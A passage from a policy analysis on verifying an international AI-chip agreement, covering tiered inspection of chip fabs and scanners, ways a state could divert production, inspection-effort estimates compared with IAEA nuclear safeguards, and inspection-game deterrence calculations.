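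The rule fails if a scanner can be delivered in secret. The public learned about Aishengna from anonymous sources, and a state that wanted to cheat would try harder to hide its scanner factories. An agreement would therefore have to cover those factories as well as the fabs, and require each maker to declare every scanner before it leaves the factory.

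## What would inspectors do at each level, and how much effort would it take?

At sites with EUV scanners, instruments would record production continuously and inspectors would visit every month. Sites with immersion scanners would get shorter visits every three months, and most sites with only legacy tools would get none. In a hypothetical example with 530 sites, this scheme would take 5,640 person-days a year, compared with the 8,200 that the IAEA spent on inspections in 1993. If inspectors treated immersion sites like EUV sites, the total would nearly triple.

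### Three ways to cheat at a fab

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) matches inspection measures to the ways a state could secretly make AI chips. It considers a hypothetical agreement under which states report every cutting-edge AI chip and every machine that makes such chips.

| Way to cheat | Measures against it |
|---|---|
| Declare the machines but understate what they produce | Instruments that count production, on the machines or their power supply; tracking of purchased materials; monitoring of everything that leaves the site |
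| Run undeclared machines inside a declared fab | Searches for undeclared machines; checks of the building against its design, to find secret rooms; tracking of purchased machines and materials; monitoring of the gates in both directions |
| Build an undeclared fab | Satellites and other national intelligence; tracking of suppliers' sales; challenge inspections of suspicious places |

Baker offers the list to show that reliable verification is possible with methods that have worked in nuclear arms control, and says it is not a policy suggestion. The list covers only cutting-edge fabs. Baker tentatively rates the whole system as highly reliable because a state would have to get past at least five layers of defense to use many undeclared chips. Only about two of those layers concern how the chips are made and moved; the others are searches for hidden chips in data centers and tips from people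 with inside knowledge.

Gate monitoring would be harder at a fab than it was at the Votkinsk missile factory, where American inspectors only had to check vehicles big enough to hold a missile. At the earlier estimate of 12 H100-equivalents per wafer, the logic for 10,000 H100-equivalents would take about 830 wafers. Fabs move wafers in boxes of 25, so these would need 34 boxes, which would fit in a van.

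There is also a way to cheat at a mature-node fab that the list doesn't cover well. The operator could start exactly the declared number of wafers on the declared machines, but print 7 nm AI chips on a few of the wafers. An instrument that counted wafers would not detect this.

Counting exposures would help a little, because a 7 nm wafer needs more of them than a 28 nm wafer. Suppose a 28 nm fab starts 40,000 wafers a month, and its immersion scanners expose 12 critical layers once each. A 7 nm wafer would need 48 immersion exposures. If the fab used 830 of its wafers a year for 7 nm chips, its total exposures would rise by only 0.5 percent, which could easily pass for ordinary rework. Supplying 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 8,300 wafers and raise the total by 5 percent, which the operator would probably have to explain.

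Inspectors would do better to check individual exposures. A scanner's log can record the time, the wafer and the mask for each one, and inspectors could pick entries at random and ask what became of the wafer. Baker gives a formula for random checks of AI chips, slightly adapted from one by Yonadav Shavit, which works equally well for log entries:

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

Here n is the number of entries to check, p is the desired chance of detection, M is the number of illicit entries and N is the total. In the example, the 830 diverted wafers account for about 40,000 of the year's 5.8 million exposures. Inspectors would have to check about 330 entries a year to have a 90 percent chance of picking at least one illicit entry. If the fab diverted enough wafers for 100,000 H100-equivalents, they would have to check only 34.

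These figures hold only if inspectors recognize any illicit entry they see. An operator might claim that the missing wafers were scrap, so inspectors would need to see the scrap. The operator might also edit the log. A sealed recorder on each scanner could prevent this by sending the inspectorate a copy of every entry as the scanner logs it, as the IAEA's electronic mailbox locks a plant's data before inspectors arrive.

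### What each level would involve

The table below illustrates how Baker's measures could be assigned to the three inspection levels. It also includes illustrative additions to Baker's list, mainly exposure logs and a register of masks. The table assumes a significant quantity of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which puts EUV scanners at the intensive level and immersion scanners at the intermediate one.

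| | Intensive | Intermediate | Declaration-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator declares | All chipmaking machines, with serial numbers and main parts; building plans; masks; daily output and scrap | Scanners, with serial numbers and main parts; deposition and etching machines; masks; monthly output and scrap | Model, serial number and location of each scanner; type of product |
| What inspectors check remotely | Exposure logs, daily; cameras and sensors at the gates; purchases of machines and materials | Exposure logs, weekly; purchases of machines and parts | Sales and service records from scanner makers; satellite images |
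| What inspectors check in person | Every month: machines, seals, wafers, scrap and a sample of log entries; searches for undeclared machines and rooms | Every three months: scanners, seals, scrap and a sample of log entries | At a few random sites: whether the machines match the declaration |
| What prompts a closer look | A scanner that goes offline without explanation; missing wafers; an unexplained shipment | More exposures per wafer; new etching or deposition machines; an upgraded scanner; a mask with no declared product | Delivery of an immersion scanner or its parts; unexplained construction; a tip |

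Masks should be registered because no scanner can print a chip without them. To make accelerators, a fab would need a full set of masks for the logic die, and the exposure log would record every use of a mask. Inspectors could compare the mask numbers in the log with the declared products without looking at the patterns, which are among a chip designer's most valuable secrets. A dishonest operator could give a secret mask the number of a declared one, so inspectors would sometimes have to check a mask itself, perhaps by asking the operator to print a test wafer with it and comparing a small area with a declared chip.

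The logs would need similar care. An exposure log can contain the dose and focus settings for every layer, which a competitor could use to copy the process. The inspectorate needs only the time of each exposure and the identity of the scanner, wafer and mask, so the recorder could leave out everything else.

Inspectors would usually begin a closer look by questioning the operator, since most anomalies have ordinary explanations. A scanner may go offline because its light source has failed, and a fab may buy etching machines because it has a new customer. If the answer was unsatisfactory, inspectors would visit at short notice. Baker notes that states with an Additional Protocol accept as little as two hours' notice for some nuclear inspections, instead of 24. Shorter notice would matter at a fab because an operator could clear out 34 boxes of wafers in much less than a day.

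The operator of an intermediate site could lighten its inspections by letting inspectors seal any scanner it did not need. A sealed scanner has no exposures to check, so inspectors would only have to confirm that the seal was intact.

### What a register of EUV scanners could settle

The declarations would give inspectors a register of all EUV scanners, which they could check in person. A 2026 dispute shows why this would be useful. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's leaders in a series of meetings that Washington believed an EUV scanner could be operating in China. The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

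ASML denied the allegation and circulated a document among officials in Washington. According to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026), ASML counted 314 EUV machines in use and 26 that their owners had decommissioned, none of them in China. It also wrote that it automatically detects when a machine loses its connection and that customers cannot move one without its help.

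The denial is credible, since ASML would be risking its export license for one customer. But all these figures come from the company under suspicion, and the US government has kept its evidence secret, so outsiders cannot check either side's account.

Inspectors could verify the register of EUV machines by visiting each one and comparing its serial number with ASML's production records. To check that ASML had not left a machine out of those records, they could also count the sets of mirrors delivered by Zeiss, the German company that makes them. If all 340 machines were accounted for, no complete ASML EUV scanner could be in China.

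A single missing machine would matter, so inspectors might as well check every machine instead of a random sample. By the IAEA's sampling formula, they would have to check 306 of the 340 to have a 90 percent chance of finding one that was missing. If the 314 machines in use were spread over 30 sites, each site would have about ten, and inspectors could read the serial numbers during a normal monthly visit. ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, so the register would gain about one a week.

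The 26 decommissioned machines would be harder to verify. They presumably no longer send data to ASML, so its automatic monitoring would not reveal whether someone had moved them. Baker proposes that inspectors watch owners destroy chipmaking machines, or leave cameras to record the destruction. For machines that owners had already taken apart, inspectors would have to trace the mirrors and light sources, or accept the owners' paperwork.

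A register of complete machines also could not settle the other half of the American allegation, which concerns parts and transport equipment. US officials think they can show that China received EUV-related parts from ASML, along with equipment for moving the machines, according to The Next Web's *The US says one of ASML’s top chip tools is in China*. ASML denies this too. To check it, inspectors would need serial numbers for the most important parts and a record of every spare that ASML had shipped. The register would also miss scanners from other makers, such as China's EUV prototype, which a team of former ASML engineers built, according to Shah, Dey and Peverieri in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*. No ASML record would include the prototype, so inspectors could learn of it only from China's own declaration or from intelligence.

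### How often inspectors would need to come

The IAEA bases its timeliness goals on conversion time. The equivalent for chips is the time from misuse of a lithography machine to working accelerators. ASML says making a chip takes up to six months, and Epoch AI's model uses five. Suppose, for illustration, that each lithography step takes 1 to 1.5 days, including the processing between steps. A 7 nm wafer with 80 such steps would then spend 80 to 120 days in the fab, and packaging and testing would take the remaining one or two months.

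A state could start partway through this process. Many fabs that make advanced chips have finished logic dies in stock, and a packaging plant has finished accelerators. A 28 nm fab would first have to convert a production line. The table's range of 6 to 12 months for this conversion is also illustrative, and it applies to a fab that copies a process that already works elsewhere in the country. Developing a new process would probably take years.

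| What the state diverts | Time to working accelerators | IAEA goal for a similar conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators | Days | 1 month |
| Finished logic dies | 1–2 months | 3 months |
| Scanner time in a fab with a working 7 nm process | About 5 months | 1 year |
| Scanner time in a 28 nm fab | 11–17 months | 1 year |

If the inspectorate copied the IAEA's goals, it would check for scanner misuse only once a year, even at EUV sites, which would be too slow. A fab that began making illicit wafers just after an annual visit could have its first accelerators after five months. That would leave seven months before the next visit to move them to a small data center that nobody could find. A state that diverts low-enriched uranium still has to enrich it further, which gives the IAEA another chance to detect the diversion. For AI chips, inspectors will probably have their best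 chances of detection at the fab and the packaging plant.

With visits every three months, inspectors would return at least two months before the first accelerators were ready, and an illicit wafer would usually still be in the building. Monthly visits would leave about four months to investigate and respond, and would give inspectors two to four chances to find each wafer.

The better reasons for visiting EUV sites more often than immersion sites are that an EUV scanner can print far more chips in the same time, and that EUV sites are more likely to have finished accelerator dies. Conversion time is not a good reason, because a wafer spends most of its time waiting or in other machines and so takes about as long to finish with either kind of scanner. SMIC's 7 nm fabs also have finished accelerator dies, although they use immersion scanners, so a site that makes accelerators, or other chips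 on a similar process, should get monthly visits whatever scanners it has.

Even with monthly visits, a state could print a significant quantity between inspections. One EUV scanner running at full capacity could print the critical layers for about 330,000 H100-equivalents in a month. An NXT:1980-series immersion scanner could print them for about 105,000 in three months. Visits can only help inspectors find the wafers before they are made into accelerators, so earlier warning would have to come from the daily and weekly logs.

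One visit a year may be too few for mature fabs, although states that have them might argue that line conversion gives inspectors plenty of time. When the IAEA estimates conversion times, it assumes that a state has made all its preparations in advance. By the same logic, a 28 nm fab might convert a line openly, call it research, and begin making AI chips only when it was ready. Its conversion time would then be five months. The conversion itself would be fairly visible, though, because the fab would need new masks, test wafers and more etching and deposition machines.

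### Adding up the person-days

Suppose the agreement covers 30 sites with EUV scanners, 100 with immersion scanners but no EUV, and 400 with legacy tools only. These numbers are invented because no public list gives the real ones. In a uniform scheme, inspectors visit every site 12 times a year and spend 10 person-days on each visit. In the graded scheme, they keep that schedule for EUV sites but make only four visits a year to each immersion site, at 5 person-days per visit. They also pick 5 percent of the legacy sites at random each year and spend 2 person-days at each site picked.

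| Sites | Number | Uniform scheme | Graded scheme | Graded, but immersion treated like EUV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 30 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Immersion | 100 | 12,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Legacy only | 400 | 48,000 | 40 | 40 |
| Total person-days a year | 530 | 63,600 | 5,640 | 15,640 |

Most of the saving comes from the legacy sites, which take up three quarters of the effort in the uniform scheme. Once inspections at these sites are light, exactly how light they are makes little difference to the total. Visiting every legacy site once a year would take 800 person-days, and the total would still be only 6,400.

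Most of the inspection effort depends on how immersion sites are treated. If negotiators lowered the significant quantity from 100,000 H100-equivalents to 10,000, the rule in the previous section would move every immersion scanner up to the intensive level, adding 10,000 person-days a year. If only the immersion sites that make advanced chips got monthly visits instead, and there were ten of them, the increase would be 1,000 person-days a year.

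The IAEA's experience gives a rough idea of the staff and budget this would take. In 1993 about 200 inspectors did 8,200 person-days of inspection. That is only 41 days each, because inspectors also have to travel, prepare and write reports. The department's budget was $65 million, or about $8,000 per person-day. At the same rates, the graded scheme would need about 140 inspectors and $45 million a year in 1993 prices. With immersion sites at the intensive level, it would need about 380 inspectors and $125 million. The uniform scheme would need about 1,550 inspectors and over $500 million.

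Five person-days may not be enough for a visit to an immersion site. In the earlier 28 nm fab example, inspectors had to check about 330 log entries a year to detect a diversion big enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 83 entries per visit, or 17 per person-day. If each entry took half an hour, inspectors would have no time left to look at the scanners. With a significant quantity of 100,000, they would need to check only eight or nine entries per visit, which would leave most of the five person-days for other work.

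Ten person-days at an EUV site also look modest compared with nuclear practice. According to an IAEA publication cited by Baker, a full inventory at a large nuclear facility can require up to ten inspectors for 7 to 14 days. That is up to 140 person-days, more than an EUV site would get in a year.

Keeping inspectors permanently at the gates would take more effort than all the visits combined. One inspector on site around the clock requires three eight-hour shifts a day, or 1,095 person-days a year. Covering 30 EUV sites would take almost 33,000 person-days a year, nearly six times the effort of the whole graded scheme. The scheme is practical only if cameras and sensors do the routine monitoring and inspectors come when something looks wrong.

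Interrupting production would probably be the largest cost. Baker estimates costs on the assumption that inspectors can verify a fab's output without stopping production, and warns that they could otherwise be much higher. If the owner of a $10 billion to $20 billion fab writes off the cost evenly over five years, each idle day wastes about $5.5 million to $11 million. Baker assumes that the average nuclear facility loses two days of production a year to inspections. The same loss at 30 EUV sites would cost $330 million to $660 million a year, several times the cost of the inspectors, even after adjusting for inflation. States and chipmakers would probably accept more inspectors in exchange for fewer stoppages.

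### What a nuclear study found

In 1996, Dougherty, Fainberg and colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States did a similar calculation for a proposed ban on making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. *Routine Inspection Effort Required for Verification of a Nuclear Material Production Cutoff* lists about 875 facilities in eight states: the five recognized nuclear powers, India, Pakistan and Israel. It multiplies the number of facilities of each type by the typical inspection effort, and compares three options.

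| Option | What states declare | What inspectors verify | Person-days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All peaceful nuclear activities | All of them, much as in NPT states without nuclear weapons, and that military production reactors remain shut | 35,000 |
| 2 | Enrichment and reprocessing plants, and facilities that store or process newly made plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Everything declared | 29,000 |
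| 3 | All nuclear processing facilities | Mainly production at enrichment and reprocessing plants, and where the product goes | 10,000 |

Reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent fuel, account for the largest share of the effort under all three options. Inspecting one takes 935 person-days a year under the first two options, while an ordinary power reactor takes 9. Option 2 drops the power reactors altogether but saves less than a fifth of the effort. Option 3 requires broader declarations than Option 2 but only a third of the effort, mainly because inspectors spend 300 person-days a year at each reprocessing plant instead of 935.

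The graded scheme for scanners most resembles Option 3, since every site makes a declaration and inspectors concentrate on a few. The nuclear estimates also support the point about staffing the gates, since 600 of the 935 person-days at a reprocessing plant go on watching the flow of material full-time. A plant that has shut down takes only 30 person-days, which suggests sealing idle scanners could save a lot of effort.

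Dougherty and colleagues did not assess whether any of the options would be adequate, so their study is not evidence that option 3, though cheaper, would catch as much cheating. They also expected large errors in their estimates, partly because some of the reprocessing plants would probably close before a treaty began. They cite an informal estimate that remote monitoring of reactors and spent fuel could save 8 to 20 percent of the IAEA's inspection effort. Savings at fabs might be larger because a scanner already records what it does, but the nuclear estimate is a reason not to expect instruments to replace most visits.

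Challenge inspections at undeclared sites would add to the routine work. The study assumes 24 a year, each with ten inspectors for 12 days, which adds 2,880 person-days. That is roughly a tenth of the total under Option 2, but it would increase the graded scanner scheme's workload by half, to about 8,500 person-days. A lighter version, with five inspectors for eight days, would add 960 person-days. Dougherty and colleagues thought other states would find this version less convincing, because the inspected state would have to agree to each visit and could delay it.

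## When would a declaration be enough for a mature-node fab?

A declaration would be enough for most fabs that own only legacy tools, if inspectors have checked it once and can check it again without warning. A fab that makes 28 nm chips on working immersion scanners would need more than a declaration, because it already has the machines that are hardest to get. To make 7 nm chips, it would need some smaller purchases and probably a year or two of work.

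### Two kinds of mature fab

Suppose one mature-node fab makes 90 nm chips for cars on dry scanners, and another makes 28 nm Wi-Fi chips on ten immersion scanners. To make 7 nm accelerators, the first would need immersion scanners and most of the rest of a modern production line. If it uses 200 mm wafers, it would have to replace nearly all its machines, because advanced chips are made only on 300 mm wafers, according to *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), congressional testimony by McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations.

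The second fab is the hard case because, by the earlier calculation, a single NXT:1980-series scanner could print the critical layers for about 421,000 H100-equivalents a year, over four times a significant quantity of 100,000. A fab with working immersion scanners therefore can't be exempted just because it has few of them.

Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker, may already be converting a fab like this. Its website lists Fab 6 in Shanghai as a 28 and 22 nm plant, but unnamed sources told Reuters that the company was preparing a 7 nm process there (Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026)). Research began in 2025, and the company planned to have capacity for a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. At 3,000 wafers a month and 12 H100-equivalents per wafer, the fab could make the logic for 100,000 H100-equivalents in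 about three months, though a new process would probably yield less.

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department told equipment makers to halt some shipments to two Hua Hong sites, Fab 6 and Fab 8a, according to The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*. Fab 8a does not appear on the company's website, and sources believed it was still under construction. Fab 6's label could accurately describe what the plant sells today without indicating what it is about to make.

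### What a 28 nm fab would have to change

The transistors in a 28 nm chip lie flat on the silicon. Since the 16 and 14 nm generation, the part that carries the current has been a thin upright fin, with the gate that switches it wrapped around three sides. To make these transistors, called FinFETs, a fab has to etch the fins, coat them evenly and add electrically active atoms to their sides.

US export rules provide a rough list of the tools a fab would need. In the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department separated tools it considers exclusive to advanced chips from tools that also have legitimate uses in older processes. The table draws on that list and adds the other things a fab would need. The last column is a judgment, since nobody appears to have tested these signs at a fab.

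| What the fab needs | Why | Where it might show |
|---|---|---|
| Finer etching machines; deposition of carbon hard masks | To cut the fins and transfer multi-patterned lines into the wafer | Purchase records, machine register |
| Plasma doping and millisecond annealing machines | To add active atoms to the fins and heat them very briefly | Purchase records, machine register |
| New measurement tools | To find defects of 21 nm or less and measure overlay to better than 0.5 nm | Purchase records, machine register |
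| Software for multi-patterning | To split a layer between masks and correct the patterns for blurring | Possibly nowhere |
| Masks | To print the new chip, with more masks than a 28 nm design needs | Mask register, orders from mask makers |
| Resist and other chemicals | To coat wafers for the extra exposures | Hardly anywhere if the line is small |
| Engineers with FinFET experience | To develop and run the process | Hiring, interviews during a visit |
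| Months of test wafers | To raise the yield | Exposure logs, scrap, a visit |

A secret line could be small. The 830 wafers a year that would supply the logic for 10,000 H100-equivalents come to about three boxes a month, so the fab might need only one or two of each special machine. Inspectors looking for a surge in purchases would probably miss so few. They would do better to look for kinds of machine that are new to the fab, especially any that the Commerce Department considers exclusive to advanced chips. Other special machines are weaker evidence, because a fab might buy them to improve its 28 nm chips.

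Service records could supplement the purchase records. *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), a summary by the Trade Compliance Resource Hub, describes eight warning signs that American regulators gave exporters. One is a mature-node fab ordering equipment it would not need at its level of technology. Another is a request to service a machine altered for more advanced work.

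But foreign suppliers can report only their own sales. Dawn reports that SiCarrier, a Chinese equipment maker backed by Huawei, supported the 7 nm research at Fab 6. A register built from ASML's sales would already be incomplete, because Shanghai Aishengna has delivered its first five immersion scanners (DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026)).

During a visit, inspectors could cut through a finished chip and use an electron microscope to see whether its transistors were flat or finned. But they would have to choose the right wafer. If 830 of a fab's 480,000 wafers a year were illicit, inspectors who picked at random would have to examine about 1,330 for a 90 percent chance of finding one.

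An exposure log would greatly narrow the search, because the few illicit wafers would have four times as many immersion exposures as the rest. The operator could hide them by giving each one a new ID every dozen exposures, so inspectors would have to check wafers as well as logs.

The reported schedule at Fab 6 suggests that a fab needs one to two years to go from research to production, even with Huawei's help. The 6 to 12 months assumed earlier was for copying a process that already worked elsewhere, so the two figures are compatible. Inspectors would have time to notice a conversion in either case, provided they were monitoring the fab.

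### How site labels can mislead

A chipmaker can sometimes rename a process without changing it. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) report in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that a new American method of measuring memory chips moved the Chinese company CXMT from just inside the export limits to just outside them. CXMT also renamed its process from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm.

Patel and colleagues also describe two SMIC fabs joined by a "wafer bridge", an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between the buildings. One fab works on advanced logic and is on the US Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it. The other officially runs only older processes and can import many tools freely. They infer from this that the fabs share equipment.

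Companies build such bridges for ordinary reasons too. Intel connects its Arizona fabs with overhead tracks to get more use out of its machines, since it can send wafers to whichever building has one free. But whatever SMIC's reasons were, the 34 boxes of wafers needed for 10,000 H100-equivalents could cross the bridge without passing a gate camera. American regulators now treat physically connected buildings as a single facility unless they have issued an opinion to the contrary, and an inspectorate should do the same.

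Fabs in separate buildings can be close enough to share machines. Patel and colleagues found that Pengjin, a start-up making gallium nitride chips, was building a cleanroom across the street from a listed fab in Huawei's network. There is a real market for gallium nitride chips in products such as phone chargers, and chip companies often settle near one another to share suppliers and workers. The location is a reason to check where Pengjin's machines are, but it doesn't prove that any were moved to the listed fab.

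The House Select Committee on the CCP found a related pattern in sales data from five large equipment makers. From 2023 to 2024, Lam Research's sales to Chinese companies under US restrictions at the time of sale fell by about $900 million. But its sales to all companies restricted by February 2025, including those not yet restricted when they bought, rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that new buyers were taking over from restricted ones. Chinese orders for ASML's NXT:1980i scanner, purportedly for mature fabs, also nearly tripled.

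The committee did not look for illegal conduct and did not accuse any equipment maker of breaking the law. Its figures are also consistent with a rush to buy before the rules tightened, or with real demand for mature chips. McGuire cites a projection that China's share of mature chip production will grow from 34 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2027.

The same ambiguity surrounds SMIC's newer fabs in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin. McGuire, who wants much tighter export controls, told Congress that evidence suggests these fabs are operating at nodes well below the advertised 28 nm, but the list of companies in the testimony does not describe that evidence. SMIC said it was building the fabs to meet demand for mature chips (Tom's Hardware's *China's Largest Chipmaker Delays New Fab, Sanctions Likely Root Cause*). Both accounts could be true, since a company can build a fab for 28 nm chips and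 later find a more valuable use for it.

Overlapping staff are another ambiguous sign. The American guidance tells exporters to be wary if a new customer shares senior managers or process engineers with a listed company. But Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip foundries move to consolidate* describes a commercial reason for SMIC and Hua Hong to work together, which is that they could pool the profits from older chips and avoid duplicating research. Their managers might then overlap even at fabs that make only what they declare. Inspectors who find shared staff should therefore ask questions, and examine the wafers to check whether the fab's declaration is accurate.

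### Secret work beside a declared site

Before 1991, Iraq did part of its secret nuclear work at a site that IAEA inspectors already visited. They came to the Tuwaitha nuclear research center near Baghdad about twice a year and confirmed that its declared reactor fuel was still there. Iraqi scientists were developing a way to enrich uranium with electromagnets in other buildings there, which the inspectors' routine access did not cover. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to extract highly enriched uranium from the declared fuel before inspectors returned, but the war interrupted the work.

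A declared fab could similarly hide an undeclared production line. Satellites could see a new cleanroom next to a 28 nm fab, but it would look like an ordinary expansion, and its need for pure water, special gases and a large power supply would not seem unusual. If inspectors could visit only the declared scanner hall, they might confirm every serial number and miss a production line next door. The declaration should therefore list every building on the site, and inspectors should have the right to enter any of them.

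Small quantities protocols suspend most nuclear inspections in states with very little nuclear material. Under the original text, a state that built a nuclear facility did not have to notify the IAEA until six months before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA's governing board addressed this weakness in September 2005 by changing the standard text so that a state no longer qualifies once it has decided to build a facility.

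The change applied to an existing protocol only if the state agreed to it. Saudi Arabia had signed the original version in June 2005. It kept that version while building a research reactor in Riyadh and gave it up only in 2024. States under light inspection have little reason to volunteer for more, so an AI agreement should include the stricter terms from the start. A fab should lose declaration-only treatment as soon as it orders an immersion scanner.

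### Do legacy tools need no visits?

Legacy tools can more than double the output of an immersion scanner by taking over the simpler layers. But inspectors would already be watching that scanner, so inspecting every legacy tool more closely would achieve little.

The best dry 193 nm machines deserve somewhat more caution, although no fab is known to make 7 nm chips on them in volume. The register should record each dry machine's overlay, and inspectors should visit after any upgrade that greatly improves it.

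A false declaration is a bigger danger than the declared machines. A state could put an immersion scanner in a fab it had declared legacy-only. In the illustrative scheme, inspectors visit a random 5 percent of these fabs each year, so they would have only a 23 percent chance of visiting that fab within five years. ASML's service records might reveal the scanner sooner if ASML had made it, but they would not reveal a Chinese-made scanner.

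Visiting half of the 400 legacy sites each year would raise the chance of reaching the fab within five years to about 97 percent. At 2 person-days per visit, this would add only 360 person-days to the scheme's 5,640, or about 6 percent. A rule of no routine visits is therefore reasonable for any one legacy fab, but not for legacy fabs as a group.

### Accelerators made from older logic

Some proposals would avoid the need for 7 nm chips by stacking memory on top of older logic dies. Older AI chips are slow partly because they cannot get data from memory quickly enough. Google's first TPU, a 28 nm chip from 2015, could perform 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but read its main memory at about a hundredth of an H100's speed. Google's engineers estimated in 2017 that using the memory from a graphics card of the time would have tripled the TPU's performance. Memory bonded directly to the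 logic could be much faster still.

Liu lists advanced packaging among the approaches that Chinese companies are exploring while they lack better scanners. In late 2025 Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University, proposed bonding 14 nm logic to 18 nm memory and predicted that the result could rival Nvidia's 4 nm chips. But a fab making 14 nm logic would not count as mature.

In 2022, researchers at Alibaba presented a chip they had built with memory bonded to 55 nm logic, an older technology that dry scanners can print. They designed it for recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, so it is weak evidence about whether similar chips could train or run large language models.

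Stacking speeds up access to memory, but it doesn't increase the amount of arithmetic that the logic can do. Existing 28 nm chips therefore give a rough idea of what is possible:

| 28 nm chip | Used for | Chips needed to match one H100's peak | Power for that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's first TPU | Running trained models | About 22 | 1.6 kilowatts |
| Nvidia's Titan X (2015) | Graphics and training | About 150 | 37 kilowatts |

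The Titan X had no dedicated hardware for the matrix arithmetic that dominates AI training, so a modern 28 nm design would do better. But at the Titan X's efficiency, a data center drawing less than 10 megawatts, the level at which satellites can reliably detect one, could match fewer than 300 H100s. Chips made at 28 nm would pose little threat to an agreement that limited only training runs on tens of thousands of H100s.

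Declaring the node alone would not be enough if the agreement also limited how states run trained models, or started monitoring at 16 H100s, as the MIRI draft does. Matching 16 H100s would take about 2,400 chips like the Titan X. At an illustrative yield of 60 percent, a 28 nm fab could make them from about 45 wafers, which fit in two boxes. The fab would not need to convert anything, and its declaration of 28 nm production would still be true. Operators would therefore have to declare what each product does as well as its node, and the register would also have to include the machines that bond memory to logic.

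### Conditions for relying on a declaration

American export rules already give some mature fabs conditional leniency. A license exception from December 2024 allows certain fabs on the Entity List to receive some tools as long as they are not making advanced chips (Trade Compliance Resource Hub). An inspectorate could offer declaration-only treatment on similar terms. With a significant quantity of 100,000 H100-equivalents, these illustrative conditions would make it defensible:

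- The site has no EUV or immersion scanners, and neither does any building connected to it.
- Inspectors have visited once to confirm a complete machine register, which includes second-hand and domestically made scanners.
- The operator gives notice when it orders a scanner, and before it moves, sells or upgrades one.
- Inspectors may enter any building on the site without advance notice, and use that right at enough randomly chosen fabs to make cheating risky.
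- The fab loses its status at once if it breaks one of these rules or acquires a machine that only makers of advanced chips need.

A fab that uses only 200 mm wafers would be the safest candidate. Inspectors could confirm the wafer size in minutes, and the operator could not change it without replacing most of the production line.

A 28 nm fab with immersion scanners could still qualify for lighter inspection. If its inventory showed that it could not make FinFETs, and sealed recorders sent its exposure logs to the inspectorate, inspectors might reasonably visit once a year instead of every three months. But they would still have to check what the scanners print for as long as the scanners are running.

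## How should effort be divided between levels and between countries?

Inspectors should put the most effort where a violator would gain the most, but every kind of machine should have some chance of being inspected. With invented values for gains and penalties, inspectors would need about a 50 percent chance of catching the misuse of an EUV scanner, 29 percent for an immersion scanner and 2 percent for a legacy tool. It is also fair to inspect a country more or less depending on what it could do with its machines, though any such rule will favor some countries over others.

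### How much inspection deters cheating

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector who cannot check everything and another party that may break the rules. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) traces work on these games to Cold War arms control. In their simplest version, a violator gains 2 if nobody inspects and loses 1 if somebody does, while complying earns nothing. Inspectors would rather avoid the expense of inspecting, but if they never inspected, the other party would always cheat. The solution is to inspect at random, two thirds of the time. Cheating then earns, on average, 2 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 0, no better than complying.

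The same reasoning works for any gain and penalty. Suppose a state gains V if it cheats undetected and loses C if inspectors catch it, which happens with probability p. On average, cheating earns it

(1 − p) × V − p × C

Deterrence means that a state can expect no more from cheating than from complying, much as *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines it. If complying earns zero, the condition becomes

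p ≥ V / (V + C)

The table applies this to the three kinds of machine. All the gains and penalties are invented.

| Machine misused | Gain (V) | Detection needed if C = 100 | If C = 10 | If C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 100 | 50% | 91% | 9% |
| Immersion DUV | 40 | 29% | 80% | 4% |
| Legacy | 2 | 2% | 17% | 0.2% |

An immersion scanner prints only about a tenth as many accelerators as an EUV scanner, but the gain for it is 40 percent as large because the first secret accelerators matter most. Once a state has enough to break the agreement, ten times as many are worth more, but probably not ten times more.

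With a penalty of 100, effort should clearly be unequal. Inspectors who aimed for 50 percent everywhere would waste most of their work on legacy tools. But if they ignored legacy tools altogether, a state could take the small gain of 2 at no risk.

Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is roughly as good as its weakest part, because a rational violator cheats where it is least likely to be caught. Their rule assumes that every way of cheating is equally attractive, and they allow for exceptions where it isn't, so the probabilities can differ between machines. With probabilities of 50, 29 and 2 percent, cheating earns a state nothing on average whichever machine it uses, so no part is weaker than the others.

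The minimum for legacy tools depends on having enough inspectors for the other machines. If inspectors could reach only 40 percent for EUV, a state with EUV scanners would expect to gain 20 by misusing one. Checking its legacy tools would not change its decision, because misusing those could never gain it more than 2. Inspections of the other machines would still matter in a state without EUV scanners.

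A cheating state could also gain more from a legacy site than from the machines declared there. If it hid an immersion scanner at the site, the gain would be 40, and inspectors would need a 29 percent chance of finding the scanner. To reach that chance within a year through visits alone, they would have to inspect about 115 legacy sites instead of 20, out of the 400 in the earlier illustrative scheme, even if they never overlooked a scanner.

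Inspectors sometimes miss violations. Kolokoltsov and colleagues account for this by dividing the required inspection probability by the chance that a visit catches a violation. If that chance is 40 percent, inspectors must visit an immersion site with a probability of 71 percent while the evidence lasts. For an EUV site the result is 125 percent, so one visit cannot be enough. Two visits would give a 64 percent chance of detection if each had an independent 40 percent chance.

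### When the penalty is weak

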